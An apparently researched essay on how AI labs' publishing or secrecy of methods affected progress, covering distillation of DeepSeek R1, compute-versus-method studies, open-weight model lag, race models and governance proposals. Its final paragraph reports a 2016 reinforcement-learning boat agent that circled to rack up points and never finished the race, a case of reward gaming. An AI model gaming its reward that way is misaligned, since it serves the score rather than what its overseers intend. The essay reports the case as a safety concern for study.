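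DeepSeek's R1 release gave rivals a reward that worked, an algorithm, an account of two approaches that had failed, and weights under a licence that explicitly allowed distillation. DeepSeek tested distillation itself by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 of R1's answers. For a small model, this worked much better than repeating R1's reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, while the same base model scored 47% after reinforcement learning.

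### Copying or rediscovery?

Within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI had offered two explanations for how DeepSeek had built it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The company also told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Both explanations could be true. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied distilling OpenAI's models on purpose, but acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models.

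But distillation can't explain the method, because OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that DeepSeek would have needed to copy. Other groups were also developing similar methods. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published a training method that used rewards for checkable answers, and Alibaba released QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model. Google released a reasoning model in December. Within days of R1's release, Moonshot described how it had trained its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. It used a different algorithm but, like DeepSeek, did not reward individual steps or use tree search.

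The success of so many groups within five months suggests that the idea was not hard to reproduce once o1 had shown it was worth funding. Much of the method, including GRPO, was already public. Most groups had lacked a reason to try it on a large scale, and OpenAI gave them one by showing o1's results, much as it had done for earlier followers with GPT-3.

### Who used R1's recipe?

About a week after R1 came out, Hugging Face began a public project to rebuild the missing training data and code. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained that the paper also omitted details needed to reproduce its results. They published an improved version of GRPO, with code and data, and used it to train the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had used. The model scored 50% on AIME, three points more than DeepSeek had achieved, after half as many training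 steps.

Mistral trained its Magistral models with a modified GRPO and deliberately avoided using other models' reasoning. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models both with GRPO and on reasoning generated by R1. Microsoft trained a small Phi model on R1's answers. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic learned anything from the paper, but OpenAI reacted to it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on Reddit on 31 January that OpenAI would produce better models but would have "less of a lead" than in previous years. A week later the company began to show customers a fuller account of its models' reasoning, though still not the original text.

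Distillation continued after R1. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax collected about 13 million of these, and when Anthropic released a new model, it switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. DeepSeek collected only about 150,000, less than a fifth of the number of answers it had used to distil R1. These counts do not show how much the companies learned from the exchanges.

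### Hiring, leaks and lawsuits

People who have built a model know things that others can't learn from its answers, such as which experiments failed. In June 2025 Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model had been public for five months by then, so Meta evidently thought experienced researchers knew more than the paper explained.

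Meta's models improved a great deal after that. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI released o3. Llama 4 Maverick scored about 11 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points behind OpenAI's best public model, according to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026. But Meta also spent heavily on computers that year, and Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

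Leaks are less common, but a single one can reveal what a lab has kept secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that developers built many variants of LLaMA after it leaked in March 2023. That July, the analysts Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong published what they said were the details OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4, including that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI never confirmed these details, but Epoch AI's database lists almost the same figure for training compute.

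Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, but American law explicitly permits rivals to discover those secrets independently or by reverse engineering. A patent holder, by contrast, can sue a rival who came up with the same invention independently. Trade-secret cases therefore mostly concern people who take files to a new employer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese start-ups.

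When an employee takes secrets to a rival, it is harder to win a case against the rival than against the employee. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged any theft or used what the employees took. California courts also refuse to enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. British law allows such agreements within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in London had to wait up to a year, by which time much of what a person knows about the best methods may be out of date.

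### How much is secret know-how worth?

A company's lead could come from secret methods or simply from more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, and fitted the equation

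ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which allows for the fact that scores flatten out as they approach 100%. The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, and they treat it as that developer's "secret sauce". Whatever remains, ε, is specific to the model.

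Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. The other terms can be converted into compute by asking how much extra compute would have had the same effect:

M = 10^(term / 0.79)

δ was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as the average small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently.

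Big companies tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell which explains their higher scores. If a researcher adds the factors to the equation one at a time, the first tends to absorb the variation it shares with the others. A Shapley decomposition avoids this by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

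Compute mattered much more for the best models. Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, at 30%, and GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, at 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone predicts an increase of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the actual 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer's methods added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier.

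Methods mattered more in smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute of the smallest model that could score 15% fell about 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and the developers' own methods contributing about equally. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. So a company does not have one secret recipe that it can apply to every model, and even its own staff may not know in advance which model will turn out well.

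### How far to trust the compute figures

The frontier result depends on compute figures that closed labs don't publish. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from a single website, LifeArchitect.ai. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released more than four months later. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth as much compute, the predicted contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the increase.

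They also repeated the analysis without those 16 models, and again found that compute mattered most. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they listed at 10^25.8 FLOP. That matches a calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its true training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of the dataset's figure. That is about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which at the study's rate would add about 0.5 to the log-odds. The actual increase was 1.8. Correcting the whole dataset would change the rate too, but most of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B probably came from better methods and data rather than more compute.

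The figures for individual developers are also shaky. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of a small developer, but the data include so few OpenAI models that the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to several hundred times. Microsoft's figure is high partly because of distillation. Its small Phi models learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the OpenAI models. Nvidia made the small model that set the 15% record by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as its teacher, and the listed compute matches the retraining alone.

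The study also excluded reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When the ten that Mertens and colleagues had left out, including o1, were added, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute. This is consistent with R1, which DeepSeek made by spending a few hundred thousand dollars to greatly improve a finished model.

A company with plenty of compute can probably get close to the leader without learning its secrets, but methods matter more to a company with less compute.

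### How long does a lead last?

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. It is an imperfect measure of the value of secrecy, because developers of open-weight models also tend to have less compute.

Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Its 2024 report looked at individual tests, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites its results. Epoch's estimates from October 2025 and May 2026 use the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete, using data from METR,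 a non-profit that tests AI. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looks only at hacking and other computer-security skills.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Individual tests | 5 to 22 months |
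| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
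| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, best model on 3 December | 3 months |

Epoch AI's first two estimates cover overlapping periods and use different methods, so the drop between them doesn't show that open-weight models suddenly caught up. The later estimates count an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counts as having matched GPT-4 with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, its 2026 estimate would have been six months.

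The gap also varies widely around its average. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1, was level with the best closed one in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka found that R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, exactly the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini. On this measure, OpenAI's new method gave it a lead of a little over four months.

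The lag for developers of open-weight models is shortest on the day of a release, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The true lag is probably longer than the combined indexes suggest. The private tests suggest a longer lag, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them harder for public tests. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, so a rival may match the public frontier while the private one is further ahead. In *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he also expects closed labs to gain an advantage by training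 directly on feedback from their users. A rival without those users couldn't copy this method even if a paper described it.

It is less clear whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. But Epoch AI's averages for the lag rose only from 3.5 to 4 months, and Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release at half of R1's.

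### Why the choice of metric matters

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four tests and rescales them against the best score of each period. It finds that no open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than 16 months old. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 was level with the frontier.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how a lead can shrink on one reasonable measure and grow on another. In its example, a leader's compute spending grows exponentially while a follower's budget stays fixed. Both improve as chips and methods get better, but the leader improves faster. If the measure has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, both models approach it and the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no ceiling, the gap persists or grows unless the measure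 rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The length of task a model can complete has no ceiling. Suppose a task has n steps and the model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task it completes with probability q is then

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

The table applies this to two invented pairs of models, with q at one half.

| | Follower's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Gap in success per step | Follower's longest task | Leader's longest task |
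|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| Later | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points | 34 steps | 138 steps |

For the same models, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 1.5, while the gap in task length grows from about 4 steps to 104.

Even a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap. Mozilla found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

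5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

A follower 4.4 months behind can manage tasks of about 34 minutes when the leader can manage one-hour tasks, and tasks of about 7 hours when the leader can manage 12-hour tasks. The gap therefore grows from about 26 minutes to about 5 hours.

The right way to measure a lead depends on the use. Chess programs keep getting stronger, but one running on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from the strongest program. The same may apply to some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once an open-weight model can do that, it matters much less that a closed model can do it better. A small lead could still decide the result when attackers compete with defenders, or when companies bid for the same contract.

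Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods reach everyone, but acknowledge that secrecy could slow the follower considerably. Their long-run result holds as long as some progress still spreads. If better chips and better methods each double what a dollar of compute can do every year, a follower who gets all the new methods gains fourfold a year. One who gets none gains only twofold, and takes twice as long to reach any given level. Real followers are somewhere in between, since they still learn from rivals' products and staff, and from companies that publish.

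## Would less publishing have slowed capabilities?

If company labs had published fewer of their methods since 2012, with the same researchers and computers, each lab could still have used its own methods, so secrecy would have directly slowed only its rivals. Secrecy also delays frontier capabilities if a rival would have made better use of a secret method, or would have improved it and published the improvement. Both happened with the Transformer. Google invented it, OpenAI used it for GPT, and Google then built BERT partly on GPT.

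The assumption of equal compute is artificial, because published results also persuaded companies to buy more computers. But the assumption helps separate the effect of knowing a method from that of spending more money.

### Why openness might have sped things up

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would happen if leading AI labs, most of which still published freely, published even more. Many people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads its benefits at almost no cost. Researchers at different companies waste less time repeating each other's work, and nobody has to negotiate over patents. Bostrom also expected more developers near the frontier, because if everyone has the same algorithms, only computers and data separate them.

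Open publication especially helps small groups. If everyone works in secret, each group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, and a group twice as large is more than twice as likely to finish first. If everyone publishes, a group can finish first by adding the last idea to what others have published, so its chance is roughly proportional to its size.

A closer race also makes it harder to slow down. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to build and test the controls for an otherwise finished system. It can take the time if it has a long lead, but if several rivals are just behind, waiting may let a less careful one overtake it.

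Even so, Bostrom expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of progress. One lab that chooses to publish more probably speeds up progress slightly. A law or custom that makes every lab publish could speed progress up or slow it down, because companies that can't keep the profits from an idea have less reason to pay for research. By the same reasoning, more secrecy could have raised research spending. Bostrom also thought much of what labs published early on might have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous.

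OpenAI is the best historical evidence for the argument that less publishing would have slowed new entrants. It trained GPT-3 within two years of taking up the Transformer, and Google then needed about 18 months to surpass that model. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, OpenAI, the company most eager to scale it up, would have had to invent it first.

The evidence that publishing spares labs from duplicating work is weaker. Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved developers copying the model only about 8% of the compute. If OpenAI had published a paper on o1, DeepSeek might have avoided two failed attempts at a reasoning model, but it still matched o1 within months.

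Bostrom's estimate of a "modest" effect is also for a small change in openness, in a field that already published most of its work. The shift from the openness of 2017 to the secrecy of 2023 is much larger, so his estimate doesn't apply to it.

### Why it might have mattered little

Less publishing might not have slowed capabilities much if compute sets the pace of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) treats the scaling laws as an example of the "bitter lesson", the view that progress in AI comes mostly from more computing power and much less from human breakthroughs. Mertens and colleagues' estimate that compute explains most performance differences at the frontier supports this view.

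If that view is right, a rough calculation shows how long the field would have waited without a given method. Suppose the method achieves the same result with 1/f of the compute. Training compute has doubled about every six months, so developers without the method reach that result after about

6 × log₂(f) months

The table applies this to four gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured or estimated.

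| Idea | Gain in compute | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Newer activation function | 1.17-fold | 1.4 |
| Newer way of marking word order | 1.44-fold | 3 |
| DeepMind's scaling rule | nearly 10-fold | 20 |
| Transformer instead of LSTM, at 2025 budgets | 846-fold | 58 |

These delays would be shorter if somebody had rediscovered the method sooner, and longer if weaker models had attracted less money for computers. The Transformer figure also rests on a long extrapolation. But the rows differ so much that it is fairly safe to conclude that most published improvements made little difference on their own, and that any large effect of openness came from a few ideas.

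It is less clear how quickly others would have found those few ideas. Several groups built reasoning models within five months of seeing o1. By contrast, OpenAI's mistaken scaling rule, published in January 2020, stood for 26 months before DeepMind corrected it, although any lab with enough compute could have tested it. Researchers seem to rediscover an idea much faster once a product shows that there is something to find. In 2017 no product pointed to the Transformer, so an unpublished Transformer might have stayed secret for a few years, even though its main ingredient, attention, was already public.

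Caputo also suggests why methods may matter more now than they did then. By early 2025, news reports suggested that several leading labs were disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, while reasoning models kept improving. Caputo notes that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. But if a company can gain a lot from a new training method without a much larger run, as DeepSeek did with R1, a rival loses more by not knowing the method.

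Spending on compute also depends partly on what labs publish. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, and these results helped justify training GPT-3. Evidence that spending pays off encourages more of it, but that evidence doesn't have to come from a paper. The release of ChatGPT led rivals to invest without revealing how OpenAI had built it, so a company could keep all its methods secret and still set off a spending race.

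### Two organisations that held work back

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" says the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it also tries to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

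Anthropic seems to have been right to hold back demonstrations as well as methods, since GPT-3's API and o1 both spurred rivals without a full account of the method. But one lab's restraint delays a capability only until another lab catches up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by about half a year at most. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

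The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit whose researcher persuaded Connor Leahy not to release a copy of GPT-2, had adopted a stricter rule a year earlier. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes its research as "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay inside the organisation "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release results only when it expected a specific benefit to safety.

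MIRI worked on the theory of how to build AI whose goals people can choose, and could not predict whether its results would also make AI more capable. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each number, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI should spread its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing results like probability theory might speed up dangerous research years later.

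It also had a more practical reason. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

MIRI expected its policy of secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely somebody was to waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its own work overall.

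MIRI's practice of withholding results probably had little effect on AI capabilities. By MIRI's own account, machine-learning researchers were not using the theories it had already published. Outsiders can't check the results it withheld, and from 2023 the organisation shifted towards policy and communications. MIRI's argument that it is hard to predict which results will advance capabilities is more useful than its own example, since Google published the Transformer as a way to improve translation.

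### What if every lab published everything at once?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), finds that complete openness would end the race, whereas Bostrom thought that more openness would tighten it. Gan models a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their compute for capabilities research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

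Lab n chooses its research share to maximise

Uₙ = e^(−H) · e^(−rTₙ) · (Π·pₙ + B)

where H is the danger that all the labs together add up over the period, Tₙ is the month in which lab n finishes, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is a commercial prize, and B is what the lab is worth without the prize. The lab's chance of winning the prize, pₙ, rises if it finishes before the others. With the values Gan chose, a lab one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.

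A lab will slow down by a month only if that month reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. With N labs that keep their findings private, it is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is the ordinary cost of waiting. The second arises because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it causes, and the third is the lure of the prize. For three labs, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month.

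If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the third term disappears. Each lab's research also moves the common frontier, so each lab bears the full danger it adds. The second term therefore disappears too, leaving only r.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute for capabilities research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
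| Private findings, prize for speed | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All findings public at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, racing labs still go faster than they would if they acted together, but the difference in risk shrinks from 69 points to 21. The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way, which gives them another reason to improve their products.

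Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal. They come late, so the publisher keeps a head start. Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. DeepMind's six-month embargo is an example of a late release. With Gan's parameter values, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^(0.075 × 6), or about 1.6.

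No period in AI's history has come close to the ideal. In the 2010s Google published its methods but kept its best datasets. Chinese companies now publish many of their designs, but usually alongside a finished model, and they compete as hard as other companies.

The rest of Gan's model supports Bostrom. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, which raises research's share of compute from 11% to 50% and then to its maximum of 95%. This assumes that each new lab brings its own compute and that the total danger at a given research share stays the same. Partial openness helps more labs reach the frontier but leaves the prize in place, so it could produce the fastest race. Partial openness is also closer to what happened after 2018 than complete openness or complete secrecy.

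### Small steps and rare leaps

Openness also affects what researchers can build on. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI tests and Formula 1 racing. In every field, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without any.

Their explanation is a simple model in which a solution has many parts. Sometimes a person starts again and picks every part anew at random. Otherwise they take the best existing solution and try new versions of one part until the result improves, then move on to the next part. If the best solution is public, everyone can make these small improvements. If it is secret, only its owner can, and everyone else has to improve a worse solution or start again and try to beat one they can't see.

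In the model, the owner's chance of setting a new record on the nth attempt falls roughly as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the owner's chance halves and everyone else's falls by a factor of 100.

Yin and Wang tested this on 19 contests to write programs for hard optimisation problems. In the early contests, entrants could always see each other's solutions, but later contests hid them for the first two days. Entrants set about 2.3 times as many records in the open phases as in the hidden ones over the same length of time. In data-science contests with hidden solutions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while other entrants' chances of setting one fell about as fast as the model predicts.

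This is good evidence that seeing the best solution speeds up small improvements. But it counts records without measuring their size, so 2.3 times as many records needn't mean 2.3 times as much progress. The risk of being copied also gives contestants no reason to hold back effort, whereas Bostrom worried that it would give companies one. Yin and Wang offer only a prediction for AI labs.

The history of AI fits the model's account of small steps. Facebook improved BERT within a year by training it longer on more text, and Chinese companies now adopt and modify each other's attention designs within months. The model's account of hidden frontiers fits less well. Rivals didn't need a rare leap to match o1, and open-weight models have stayed a few months behind on combined indexes since 2023, whereas the model predicts a growing gap. Company secrets leak through products, staff and other labs'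 papers in ways that hidden contest entries don't.

### Whom withholding delays

Secrecy delays only those who have no other way to get the same thing. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies this idea to model weights. Attackers with money and skill can steal a restricted model, copy it through its answers or find a foreign substitute. Many defenders can't. If group i finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, the share still without one after t years is

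e^(−λᵢt)

This is also how much that group gains on average if the owner releases the model. Each additional route to a substitute raises λ. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 39% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders still have no substitute, so a release would help the defenders more than the skilled attackers. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because casual attackers have almost no other route and would gain the most, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

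The same reasoning applies to methods, with strong and weak labs in place of attackers and defenders. GPT-3 is a good example, because DeepMind had a better model after about seven months, while most researchers waited 23 months for the weights of a similar one. Publishing fewer details would mainly have made those researchers wait longer.

Delaying weak groups slows the frontier only if some of them would have become leaders. Some did, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and it would have been hard to identify either in advance.

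In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, the speed of a country behind the leader is its own research plus a fixed fraction of the gap:

speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second part represents ideas that spread from the leader. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These assumptions imply that δ is about 0.11 a month and that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. The share falls as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn from the leader.

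If the 81% estimate were right, cutting off all diffusion would at first reduce the follower's speed to about a fifth of what it was. But the estimate depends entirely on the two assumed times, and it covers every way that ideas spread, so stopping publication would remove only part of the 81%.

### Should governments restrict algorithmic findings?

Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose going further than voluntary secrecy. They want countries to be able to halt dangerous AI development, mainly by monitoring the chips it needs. Every method that saves compute makes this harder, because the same development then needs fewer chips, which are harder to detect. Barnett and Scher therefore argue that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk "algorithmic secrets" and protect them from theft.

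They present this as an area for research and list legal precedents to study. The American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. The "born secret" doctrine classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside the government. They also list prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

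Computer-security researchers have long argued against relying on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But a company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is, and outsiders can't find the flaws before an attacker does.

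The security argument for openness is about protecting a system that already exists, while Barnett and Scher want to stop people from building a dangerous one. A cipher can stay secure after publication because its key is secret, but a published training method has no such protection. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that openness helps defenders if there is something to fix. It helps much less when the danger is that a method makes powerful models cheap to build.

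Rediscovery and geography are stronger objections. An American rule would not bind the Chinese companies that now publish many of the designs shared by open-weight models. Companies maintained the GPT-2 delay by custom until two students ended it. A rule with legal penalties would hold better at home, but without agreement abroad it would do little more than handicap the countries that adopted it.

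Caputo suggests a less restrictive approach, in which regulators monitor algorithmic innovation as well as data and computing power, and developers have to be more transparent, with protections for civil liberties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this threshold can miss a model whose abilities come from a better method. A regulator that knew about the method could identify such a model without revealing the method to the developer's rivals.

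Either approach requires officials to recognise an important method early. In 2017 they would have had to pick out a paper on machine translation.

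## Did open publication help safety research as much as capabilities?

Safety research is a minority of what companies publish about generative AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Companies wrote 383 of these, about 15% of their papers, and universities wrote 795, about 12% of theirs.

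Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided credit for each paper among the institutions in proportion to their number of authors. The table uses these shares and covers all the generative AI papers, including those on safety.

| Publisher | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
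| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

In safety research alone, Google wrote more papers than any of the six universities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each received far more citations for their safety research than any of the universities did.

The companies wrote mostly about alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and about testing models before release. Universities did most of the work on bias. They also wrote 53 papers on medical uses and 53 on misinformation, about six times as many as the companies' nine and eight, although they published only 2.3 times as many generative AI papers overall. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. Companies may study these problems privately, since they have records of how people use their products,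 but outsiders can't see those records or the results.

The counts leave out system cards, where companies now report many of their safety tests, and miss OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues put its citations at 13,000, more than the total for everything Anthropic published in the period. Including the paper would raise OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters.

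The answer also depends on how safety research is defined. Strauss and colleagues counted benchmarks of what models can do and work that makes models more helpful as safety research, though both are useful to a capabilities team. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used a narrower definition and found only 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The later, peer-reviewed version of *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same papers as the original, so it adds no evidence about the period after March 2025.

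No study has compared how much open publication helped safety and capabilities research, and even a perfect count of publications would not show which gained more. Researchers can express a capabilities gain as the compute it saves, but safety has no comparable unit, and nobody can count the accidents that a published warning prevented. A comparison would also need to estimate how soon others would have found each result on their own. The most useful evidence is therefore a case in which one published method helped both kinds of research.

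### Learning from human feedback

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat learned to go round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It still scored about 20% higher than human players on average. People often recognise what they want when they see it but can't write it down as a score. Safety researchers worried that this problem would be dangerous in a more powerful system.

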